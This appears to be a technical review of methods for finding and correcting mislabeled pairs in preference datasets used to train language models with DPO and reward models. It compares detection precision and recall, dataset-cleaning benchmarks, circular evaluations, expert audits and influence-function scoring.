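Across the four thresholds Luo and colleagues tried, PLC-DPO's precision ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 and the mean-shift method's from 0.18 to 0.22. Both methods found nearly every flipped label, but most of their flags were false alarms. PLC-DPO doesn't produce explicit flags, so the researchers counted a label as flagged when "flipped" was its most probable state. PLC-DPO measures margins against their average, so it is not surprising that this rule flagged many correct labels.

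RW-DPO and trimmed logistic regression were both far more precise. Trimmed logistic regression only discards comparisons, so the higher precision doesn't depend on estimating how reliable each label is. Luo and colleagues also ran RW-DPO with settings that allow full reversal and counted only the labels it reversed. Precision was 98% or 99%, and recall rose from 27% at the lowest threshold to 85% at the highest.

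These conditions were favorable because the researchers again tuned every method on correct labels, the model had the same mathematical form as the true preferences, and they flipped labels only on fairly clear comparisons. Luo and colleagues then tested RW-DPO on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with labels flipped at random. The table shows RW-DPO's flags in the second epoch.

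| Planted flips | Labels flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 17.9% | 30% | 50% |

The method missed about 70% of the flips at every noise level. Precision rose mainly because there were more flips to find. Under the same normal assumption as before, these results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66, close to PLC-DPO's 0.731, although the two methods performed very differently in the simulations. Recall was probably poor because the language model ranked only about 63% of clean test pairs correctly after two epochs. RW-DPO's weights also never fell below 0.54, so it reduced the influence of suspicious labels without reversing any.

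In the same experiment, Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped labels by almost exactly the same amount. This seems to contradict the scores of 0.473 and 0.197 that Cho and colleagues reported, but timing may explain much of the difference. Scores recorded during a single epoch are effectively held out, whereas Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model, which had trained on every pair twice. RW-DPO's weights came from the second epoch, when the model had trained on each pair about once, so PLC-DPO was measured after more memorization. The two papers also used different models and datasets.

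*Two Minds Better Than One* has the highest detection figures for a language model. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels, apparently in the carefully curated Skywork-Reward dataset, then flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Precision was 83% with collaborative training and 78% with an ordinary reward model, compared with 40% by chance. Recall was the same because the number of flags equaled the number of flips. On the normal assumption, the AUROC would be about 0.94 with collaborative training and 0.90 with the ordinary model. Most of the success came without any correction during training, and was probably due more to curated pairs with a clear winner than to the choice of method.

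### Why natural errors are harder to find

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which makes the errors easier to detect. Random flips fall on easy pairs as often as on difficult ones, while annotators' real mistakes are probably concentrated on close pairs. In the simulations, RW-DPO found 98% of the flips when all of them were on very clear comparisons, but 70% when less clear ones were included. Random flips also leave out systematic errors, and the same method went wrong in other simulations where flips were tied to an irrelevant feature.

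Xu and colleagues tried to plant more realistic errors. They built a random logistic model of features such as length, adjusted it to give the desired share of flips, and flipped every label whose flip probability under that model exceeded 0.8. With 40% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 58.6% for ordinary DPO. A plot shows that the predicted flip probabilities clearly separate the flipped labels from the others, but the paper gives no AUROC, precision or recall.

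This is good evidence that a model can recover from errors that follow a simple rule, but the test favored FA-DPO. The planted errors came from the same kind of model that FA-DPO uses to predict them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but the rule for planting flips also used length. The chosen answers in HH_Golden are also so much stronger than the rejected ones that ordinary DPO ranks 98.9% of test pairs correctly when there are no flips. Human errors need not follow a rule based on length, and the better answer is often much less obvious.

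Errors in the original labels distort the measurements too. If 150 of 1,000 labels are already wrong and researchers flip 200 at random, about 30 of the flips will turn a wrong label into a right one.

| | Label now wrong | Label now right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flip | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Original label | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector would flag the 290 wrong labels. Researchers who count only planted flips as errors would give it a precision of 59%, a recall of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85. They would count the 120 wrong labels that were not planted as false alarms, and the 30 planted flips that left the label correct as misses.

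Published scores can therefore understate how well a method finds random slips. With the error rates in this example, a measured AUROC of 0.731 would correspond to a true one of about 0.83 if the original errors were as easy to find as the planted ones. That assumption is doubtful for errors on close pairs and fails for errors that annotators share, because the model gives those labels positive margins.

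## Do better models after cleaning prove that the flagged labels were wrong?

Researchers know which labels are wrong when they flipped them on purpose, but not when annotators made the mistakes. They therefore usually judge the cleaning of a real dataset indirectly, by training one language model on the cleaned data and another on the original, then comparing the two models' answers. If the model trained on the cleaned data does better, that doesn't by itself prove that the flagged labels were wrong.

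### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, made this comparison systematically with PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods. Two use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to score both answers. Six use reward models, and five use rules of thumb based on properties such as the complexity of the prompt. Yeh and Li applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs.

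One method, which follows the Fudan ensemble, trains eight models on the target dataset with different random seeds, averages their margins, and removes or reverses the pairs with the lowest averages. The models score the same pairs they were trained on. None of the 13 methods uses cross-fitting, which would score each pair with models that weren't trained on it. Another method scores each pair with six public reward models and flags it if at least four score the rejected answer higher. A stricter version requires all six to do so.

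A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the average reward, which is comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Own models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own models, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
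| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Removing pairs with the dataset's own models helped on HH-RLHF, helped slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF, made almost no difference on HelpSteer2 and hurt on UltraFeedback.

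Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each cleaned model with the uncleaned one on 200 test prompts. They reported win-tie rates, which count a tie as a success for the cleaned model, so two equally good models that tied on 30% of prompts would each score 65%. Own-model removal looks better by this measure, with scores of 68%, 68%, 66.5% and 63.5% on the four datasets. But it scored 68% on UltraFeedback even though the average reward fell, so the rewards are probably the better guide.

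In further tests, majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 comparisons across DPO and seven other training algorithms. Across five base models, it did so in all ten comparisons on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on the other two datasets. However, the vote uses what six other models learned from other data, so its success provides little evidence about whether a dataset's errors can be found from that dataset alone.

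### Picking the best of four runs

Anyone using the own-model method has to decide how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li tried removing four different shares of the pairs and put the best-performing one in their main results, but the average rewards for all four are less impressive.

| Share removed by own models | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
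| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

Only 6 of the 16 cleaned models beat the uncleaned model for their dataset. The best of the four cleaned models beat the uncleaned one on three of the four datasets, which is about what chance alone would produce. If removing the flagged labels had no effect and the five runs on a dataset differed only by chance, each run would be equally likely to score highest, so the best cleaned model would beat the uncleaned one 80% of the time.

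The results also change erratically as the share changes. On HelpSteer2, going from 10% to 20% raised the reward by 0.88, while the reported gain over no cleaning was only 0.03. Such jumps could come from random variation between training runs, but the paper has no error bars from repeated runs. It instead cites scores from different reward models, which show variation between judges rather than between training runs.

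In the scores from two other reward models, removing the data that a model had flagged in its own training set beat no cleaning only for HH-RLHF. Removing data by majority vote beat no cleaning in seven of eight cases.

The steady decline on UltraFeedback is surprising, because Selective DPO got large gains there by dropping the hardest half of the pairs. Selective DPO used held-out losses, a different benchmark and different training settings, any of which could explain the contrast. The effect of removing low-margin pairs evidently depends on more than how many labels are wrong.

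In a fairer test, researchers would choose the share of pairs to remove using one set of prompts and report results on another. They would also train models after removing the same number of pairs at random, and run both methods several times. For example, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active and random selection of training pairs for DPO, reports means and variances over several random seeds.

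### Why removing a pair usually beats reversing it

Five of the detection methods in PrefCleanBench come in two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that reverses their labels. Removal gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. We would expect this if many flagged labels were not wrong.

Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 1,000 pairs. The label is right in 700 and wrong in 100, and in the other 200 neither answer is better. A detector flags 250 pairs, most of them from the last group.

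| | Label right | Label wrong | No better answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| After removing the flagged pairs | 650 | 50 | 50 | 750 |
| After reversing their labels | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Only a fifth of the flagged labels are wrong, but removing all the flagged pairs halves the number of wrong labels in the dataset. It also removes most of the ties, which are pairs where neither response is better and the label is arbitrary. Reversing the flagged labels instead corrects 50 and spoils 50, so the number of wrong labels stays the same. The flagged ties also stay in the dataset, with their arbitrary labels reversed.

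Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Models usually answer such prompts with generic or invented text, so reversing the label only changes which of two weak answers the model learns to prefer.

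By the same reasoning, reversing labels should work better than removing the pairs only if most of the reversed labels were wrong. In defense of correcting labels, Cho and colleagues argue that a reversed label can teach the model something that a deleted pair can't. On HH-RLHF, reversing the pairs that all six reward models rejected gave a reward of 6.84, against 6.28 for removing them. Perhaps these pairs included many simple labeling mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the unanimously rejected pairs and removing them each cut the reward by about half.

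That last result is hard to explain by label errors alone. The pairs that a majority of the six models reject include every pair that all six reject. Removing only the unanimous cases lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing all the majority-rejected pairs raised it to 8.48. If the unanimous cases were mostly wrong labels, removing them alone should have helped. Scores from the other two reward models also showed a large drop and a large rise, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result. An unlucky training run might explain it, or the two groups of pairs may affect training in ways that have little to do with whether their labels are right.

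### How cleaning can help without finding errors

Some of the most successful methods in PrefCleanBench don't use the labels, so their success can't come from finding wrong ones. One of them uses a language model to tag the topics and intentions of each prompt, then keeps 6,000 prompts chosen for the variety of their tags. On HH-RLHF, this removes about 96% of the data. The average rewards on the four datasets were 6.77, 3.91, 7.17 and 6.68, all higher than with own-model removal.

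Removing a pair could also help by changing the imitation stage, which Yeh and Li repeated on each cleaned dataset. Removal took the pair's chosen answer out of the examples the model learned to copy, so if both answers to a prompt were bad, the model no longer imitated one of them. Reversing the label made the model imitate the formerly rejected answer instead. Some of the difference between treatments may therefore come from imitation rather than preferences. Giving every model the same imitation stage and cleaning only the DPO data would separate the two effects.

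Removal also changes which answers remain in the DPO data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no direct way to make excellent answers more likely if the dataset contains none like them. A filter could help by raising the share of strong answers, or hurt by removing them, even if every label were correct.

Two successful filters make nearly opposite choices. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps pairs with large margins, using both an outside reward model and the implied rewards of small DPO models. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback chosen this way raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 points compared with training on all of it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. It ranks margins by signed value, so it starts with the most negative ones, which an error detector would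 flag first. This beat training on the full data in over 67.5% of cases, on four datasets that included UltraFeedback. If a better model proved that the discarded labels were wrong, nearly every label would be wrong in any dataset on which both methods worked.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language* reports that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. Whether the label is correct doesn't change between models, so a pair's effect on training can't directly measure whether its label is correct.

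Simulations with known errors also show that a method can help a model without reliably finding the errors. Luo and colleagues found that at most 37% of the labels PLC-DPO flagged had been deliberately flipped, yet in most of the related simulations its estimates were closer to the true preferences than those of ordinary DPO.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their evaluation "can not quantify the recall and false positive rate" of the cleaning methods, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. They suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels. An easier control would be to remove unflagged pairs that match the flagged ones in prompt quality and answer similarity. If that produced the same improvement, the flags would have added nothing beyond finding pairs with poor prompts or similar answers.

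### When a model's corrections become the ground truth

Evaluation becomes circular when researchers use a model to correct the labels and then treat the corrected labels as the truth. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) did this while testing a way to reduce human labeling. Its method first trains a reward model on labels from GPT-4o. People then relabel a small share of the pairs with low margins, the researchers train a new reward model on the improved data, and the cycle repeats.

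To test this without hiring annotators, they used the human labels already in HH-RLHF and in OpenAI's TL;DR summarization data. They worried, reasonably, that errors in those labels would make their method look worse than it was. So they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label with a negative margin, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as ground truth for all their experiments.

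After this step, every label agrees with the reward model used to correct the data. "Human preference" in the experiments therefore means whichever response in a pair that model scores higher. Relabeling 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and relabeling 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When the researchers used the resulting reward model to label all of HH-RLHF and trained another on those labels, accuracy reached 91.8%.

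These figures measure agreement with labels that a reward model had corrected. Agreement this high with the original annotators would be remarkable, since the reward model that Revel and colleagues examined, though much smaller, agreed with only 74% of the HH-RLHF labels it had been trained on. A reward model can learn to reproduce another reward model's labels much more easily than it can predict a crowd worker's choices. The correction had also removed the human labels that are hardest for a reward model to predict, which a method that relies on reward models is most likely to get wrong.

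In the dataset described earlier, annotators favored the longer answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, although the shorter one was always better. Correcting it this way would leave all 1,000 labels wrong. With those labels as ground truth, any detector that had learned to prefer long answers would get a perfect score, while a careful person who preferred the shorter answers would score zero.

The experiments do support the narrower claim that relabeling low-margin pairs recovers the corrected labels much more efficiently than relabeling random ones. When the researchers ran the cycle without relabeling, accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed around 75%, so the improvement came from the new labels rather than from the model repeating its own judgments. But those labels came from the corrected set, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

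### Do the win rates justify the correction?

Xu and colleagues justified their ground truth by training language models on it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to imitate chosen answers, then trained it further with DPO on either the original or the corrected labels. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each DPO model's answers with those of the imitation-only model on 4,000 test prompts.

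| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the model's reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

They conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. For that to be true, more than half of the reversed labels must have been wrong, or over 12.5% of all labels in HH-RLHF and over 10% in TL;DR.

The HH-RLHF result is good evidence that the corrected labels were more useful for training this model, at least by Claude's judgment. If the two win rates were independent, the margin of error on their difference with 4,000 prompts would be about 2.2 percentage points, well below the 4.7-point gain. The TL;DR gain of 0.8 points is within that margin. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs.

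Even the HH-RLHF gain doesn't show how many of the reversed labels were wrong. Reversing honest minority choices pushes the model further toward the majority's taste, and a judge with the same taste will prefer the result. The researchers also reversed a much larger share of pairs than the Fudan study they cite as precedent, which reversed only the 10% with the lowest margins. Near a margin of zero, GPT-4 had agreed with the original label slightly more often than not.

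Their other results weaken the argument further. They also trained models with DPO on GPT-4o's labels, on GPT-4o's labels with some chosen at random and replaced by labels from the corrected set, and on labels from their own method.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random replacements | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
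| "Human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "Human" figures are identical to those for the corrected labels, so the full human annotation that RLTHF claims to beat apparently consists of labels that a model had revised. RLTHF beats the original human labels by a wider margin.

But RLTHF's reward models agreed with the ground truth on only about 90% of test pairs, yet their labels produced better language models than the ground truth did. If a higher win rate showed that labels were more correct, RLTHF's labels would be more correct than the ground truth used to grade them. The researchers attribute the result to noise and bias remaining in the human data. They may well be right, but then the corrected labels aren't a reliable ground truth. If they are wrong, win rates don't measure how correct the labels are. In either case, the win rates can't show what the researchers used them to show.

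### Evaluations that share the cleaner's bias

Training and test labels are most obviously likely to share a bias when the same annotators produce both. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with a bias toward length, suppose that a model trained on the original labels prefers the longer answer in 90% of similar test pairs. If the test labels favor the longer answer 80% of the time, independently of the model's mistakes, the model's test accuracy is 74%. Cleaning removes the training labels that favor shorter answers, and the new model prefers the longer answer every time. Its test accuracy rises to 80%, while the share of pairs that it ranks correctly falls from 10% to zero.

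Cross-fitting doesn't prevent this. Relabeling a random sample of test pairs would help, if the labelers follow written criteria, look up the facts, and can't see the original labels or the flags.

The judge may also share the biases of the model that cleaned the data. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o cleaned the data and compared the finished models under the same instructions, which included considering the "level of detail". A filter that favored long answers could then produce a model whose answers the judge rated higher because they were long. Even so, removing the pairs that GPT-4o rejected gave win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. In *RLTHF*, by contrast, the instructions to Claude called for concise answers.

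To separate quality from length, researchers could compare answers of similar length, or have the judge score the same answers under both kinds of instructions. If the cleaned model wins only when the judge rewards detail, the improvement is probably stylistic. People could also compare the answers blind, using detailed criteria. Yeh and Li report high agreement between GPT-4o and human judgments on 50 HH-RLHF examples, but people can favor longer answers too.

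A separate judge can still be biased if it is related to the models used to produce or clean the data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favored models trained on data from models related to the judge. The average bias was 19.3% when the model that wrote the data was derived from the judge, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. In PrefCleanBench, the reward model that scored the answers, *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, was not one of the six voters, but it wasn't independent of them. Its model card lists HelpSteer2 and 80,000 pairs from the developer Skywork among its training data. Later versions of those pairs were also used to train at least two of the voters, Skywork's own model and the *INF Outcome Reward Model*. A judge trained on separate data would make the advantage of voting more convincing.

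Filtering the test pairs with the score being tested makes the result circular, even with an independent judge. Suppose a reward model agrees with 700 of 1,000 test labels. Removing the other 300 pairs as "noisy" raises its accuracy from 70% to 100% without changing the model, and so does reversing their labels. Skywork filtered part of its training data in a similar way, keeping only the pairs from a safety dataset on which one of its reward models agreed with the label. That can be a sensible way to choose training pairs, but a test set built this way would favor any model with preferences similar to the filtering model's.

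Researchers can avoid this by setting the test pairs aside before any cleaning and leaving them unchanged. If some test labels look wrong, people can check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged labels, and the researchers can report accuracy separately against the original and the verified labels.

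## What evidence from outside the dataset can check the flags?

Experts can check the flags most directly by relabeling a random sample of the flagged pairs and another of the unflagged ones. A few hundred judgments can show roughly how many errors a detector finds and misses. Other sources of evidence cost less per pair, but they may contain some of the same mistakes as the original labels.

### An audit of 400 pairs

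Suppose a detector flags 20,000 of the 100,000 pairs in a dataset. Experts relabel 200 random flagged pairs and find 120 wrong labels, then relabel 200 random unflagged pairs and find 10.

| | Pairs in dataset | Pairs relabeled | Errors found | Estimated errors in dataset | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 200 | 120 | 12,000 | 10,600 to 13,400 |
| Not flagged | 80,000 | 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,600 to 6,400 |

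Precision is 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. The detector found about 12,000 of an estimated 16,000 errors, so its recall is about 75%. It could have missed between 1,600 and 6,400 errors, which would put recall between 88% and 65%. These ranges come from the usual 95% formula, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is rough when the count is as small as 10. An exact binomial calculation gives a range of about 1,900 to 7,200 missed errors.

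Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the unflagged sample, because each error in it represents 400 errors in the dataset, compared with 100 for each error in the flagged sample. Any extra expert time should therefore go to unflagged pairs. If experts relabeled 800 of them and again found a 5% error rate, the range for missed errors would narrow to about 2,800 to 5,200.

Experts who checked only flagged pairs would not learn how many errors the detector had missed. They would find 60% precision whether it had missed 1,000 errors or 24,000, although recall would be 92% in the first case and 33% in the second. The second case is plausible if the annotators shared a bias.

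The experts shouldn't see the original label or the flag. If knowing about the flags led them to call 20 more of the flagged labels wrong and to overlook 5 of the 10 errors in the unflagged sample, precision would appear to be 70% and recall 88%, even though the detector hadn't changed. Seeing the original labels could bias them the other way, since they might defer to the first annotator on close pairs. To avoid both problems, researchers can shuffle the two samples together and put the two answers in random order. The experts should also be able to call a tie, and researchers should decide beforehand whether a tie counts as an error.

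Expert mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If experts misjudge 3% of pairs, about 6 of the 10 apparent errors in that sample will be correct labels. Allowing for this would cut the estimate of missed errors from 4,000 to about 1,700 and raise recall to 88%, while precision would hardly change. A second expert should therefore review the apparent errors, mixed with other pairs so that the expert can't tell which are which.

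### What makes a new label better than the old one?

An expert is unlikely to repeat an annotator's careless mistake but may well share the annotator's preference for long or confident answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the relabeling procedure matters. The same annotators relabeled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time. The researchers then used each set to improve a reward model and measured the model's average benchmark score.

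| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No relabeling | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Before relabeling, the three sets had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain from a plain second look may be chance. The full protocol helped much more. It required annotators to look up facts and have a language model run any code, though annotators made the final decision. Benchmark scores measure label errors only indirectly, but several of these benchmarks include answers that researchers can verify.

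A language model drafted the guidelines, so they are also a source of some outside influence. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed guidelines may not capture minority preferences. This limitation is acceptable for a dataset meant to follow a written standard, but not for one meant to record what individual annotators like.

This kind of review is slow. At ten minutes a pair, the 400-pair audit would take about 67 hours, and relabeling all 20,000 flagged pairs would take more than 3,300. Even careful review leaves some uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues judged the rejected answer better in 25% of their HH-RLHF sample, but sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 7 points. A different team might also have judged helpfulness and harmlessness differently.

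### Several annotators on the same pair

Extra labels from ordinary annotators cost less than expert review and can help separate slips from contested choices. Three new labels that all contradict the recorded one are useful evidence of a slip, but they don't prove it, because this can also happen when the choice is contested. Suppose slips reverse 10% of labels and the recorded label names the less popular answer. Three new labels will all contradict it about 69% of the time if 98% of annotators prefer the other answer, and about 32% of the time if only 73% do.

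Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the right verdict for each pair and the reliability of each annotator together. Their method starts with a guess about the verdicts, measures how well each annotator matches them, gives the reliable annotators more weight, and repeats. The probability that verdict t is right for a pair is proportional to

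π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is how common verdict t is overall, and Cⱼ(t, yⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives the verdict yⱼ when t is right. A verdict is either a preference for one of the two answers or a tie.

Suppose ties aren't allowed, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, while two annotators who are each right 60% of the time prefer answer B. A majority vote would choose B. But if A and B were equally likely to be right before the votes, the odds in favor of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, so A is probably the better answer.

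Huang and colleagues applied the method to 10,461 MultiPref pairs with 227 annotators and to 11,824 HelpSteer2 pairs. It raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with weighting all annotators equally. If those estimates are right, neither answer is better in many of the pairs where a reward model contradicts the label, so there is no correct preference to restore. However, the researchers didn't check the new verdicts against expert labels. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, though the labels in that position may come from several people.

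The formula multiplies the probabilities because it assumes that annotators err independently. If most of them share a bias, the method gives less weight to the few who judge correctly. Also, few public datasets have repeated labels.

### How independent are public reward models?

Public reward models can score a whole dataset with little compute, and removing pairs by majority vote was the most successful cleaning method in PrefCleanBench. But a vote is more reliable than a single model only if the models' errors differ. Suppose six models each misrank 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, four or more will be wrong on the same pair only 1.7% of the time. If they all make the same errors, this will happen 20% of the time.

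Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Two other popular public models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, were both trained on Preference 700K, which combines data from eight sources. Anyone using either model to check a public dataset should first find out whether that dataset is among the eight.

Researchers can start by reading the model cards, tracing merged datasets back to their sources and searching for shared text. To keep benchmark questions out of their training data, Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then applied stricter checks, using shorter runs and including the answers. A similar search could look for text shared between a reward model's training data and the dataset it is supposed to check.

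If the training data are secret, the audited pairs can also help test whether two models make independent errors. If each model is wrong on 20% of these pairs, independent errors would overlap on about 4% of them. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model adds little. Some overlap is normal even without shared data, because many models get the same hard pairs wrong. A model that agrees with the dataset's original errors much more often than with similar errors in newly collected pairs may have trained on the dataset.

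Models trained on different data may still share a bias, which researchers can test for by varying style and substance separately. RM-Bench does this with pairs of answers, one correct and one containing a small error. When the answers were similar in style, the INF Outcome Reward Model ranked 80.0% of pairs correctly, but this fell to 54.0% when the wrong answer had the better style. For an earlier Skywork model based on Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. If both models disagreed with a label that favored a plain but correct answer, that would be weak evidence against the label.

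### Language models as judges

A language model can judge both answers without being trained on the dataset's preference pairs, but it may still share their biases. For example, a model related to GPT-4 would be a poor check on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. Yeh and colleagues note that when GPT-4 repeatedly compares subtly different answers, its choices can split about evenly, and that judges can favor an answer because of its position. Running each comparison several times in both orders reveals unstable verdicts but not a consistent bias.

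In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, filtering new training pairs with several language models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, a gain that may be due to chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering without those examples, but it also made the models less independent of the human labelers.

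These results may not apply to current judges. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with verifiable answers, GPT-4o scored 59.8% in the same paper, while the later o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Researchers can test a newer judge on the expert-labeled audit pairs before using it on the rest of the dataset.

### Tracing a training pair's effect on trusted pairs

A small set of trusted pairs can also help rank the whole dataset. The κ in the earlier formula measures how strongly a pair moves its own margin. An influence function measures how strongly it moves the loss on other pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this formula:

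influence of pair i = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the training loss on pair i, L(trusted) is the total loss on the trusted pairs, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest. H measures the curvature of the training loss over the whole dataset, and the parameters move less in directions where the curvature is higher. Giving pair i slightly more weight moves the parameters by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and the formula gives the resulting change in the trusted loss. A large positive value means that training on the pair makes the model worse on the trusted pairs, so its label is suspicious.

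H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the gradients. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

They tested the method on two samples of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs. In one, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer. In the other, they reversed 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic answer. The table gives each method's AUROC for finding the reversed labels.

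| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the average trusted pair | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a single verdict on each pair, so they have no AUROC. At the same false alarm rate, influence functions found more of the flipped labels than either model. They beat GPT-4o by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and Gemini by 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy.

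The ranking was good, but most flags were false alarms. A cutoff that caught 80% of the length flips also flagged about a third of the other labels, so only about 14% of its flags were planted errors. For sycophancy, the share of planted errors among the flags was about 6%. Some of the other flagged labels may be natural errors, which this calculation counts as false alarms.

The comparison with the model's own confidence is also unfair to reward models. Min and colleagues trained the model for four epochs on the same pairs it scored, so memorization may have hidden many of the flipped labels. They didn't test held-out margins, which are the stronger alternative.

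### The trusted pairs decide what counts as an error

In the length experiment, the trusted labels came from ordinary HH-RLHF annotators rather than experts, and covered only the 2,629 validation pairs in which the annotator had chosen the shorter answer. This selection made the test easier, because every planted flip favored the longer answer. If the training sample had the same mix of lengths as the validation set, flagging every label that favored a longer answer would have given an AUROC of about 0.7. Influence functions did better than that, so their flags reflected more than answer length.

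When the researchers instead used validation pairs in which the annotator had chosen the longer answer, the AUROC fell to 0.202, meaning the method ranked most of the planted flips as less suspicious than correct labels. A trusted set that shares the annotators' bias can therefore be worse than no trusted set.

The trusted pairs also need to resemble the training data. With 145 trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, the AUROC for length bias was only 0.620, about the same as using the model's own confidence. The number of trusted pairs mattered less, since performance leveled off at about 50 for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. Fifty expert-labeled pairs are affordable, but choosing them requires some idea of which bias to look for.

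Min and colleagues also looked for natural errors in the original labels. Four people, two of them authors, relabeled the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random pairs for each bias. They saw the answers in random order, without the original labels, and could call a tie.

| Pairs relabeled | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
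| Sycophancy, 100 most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

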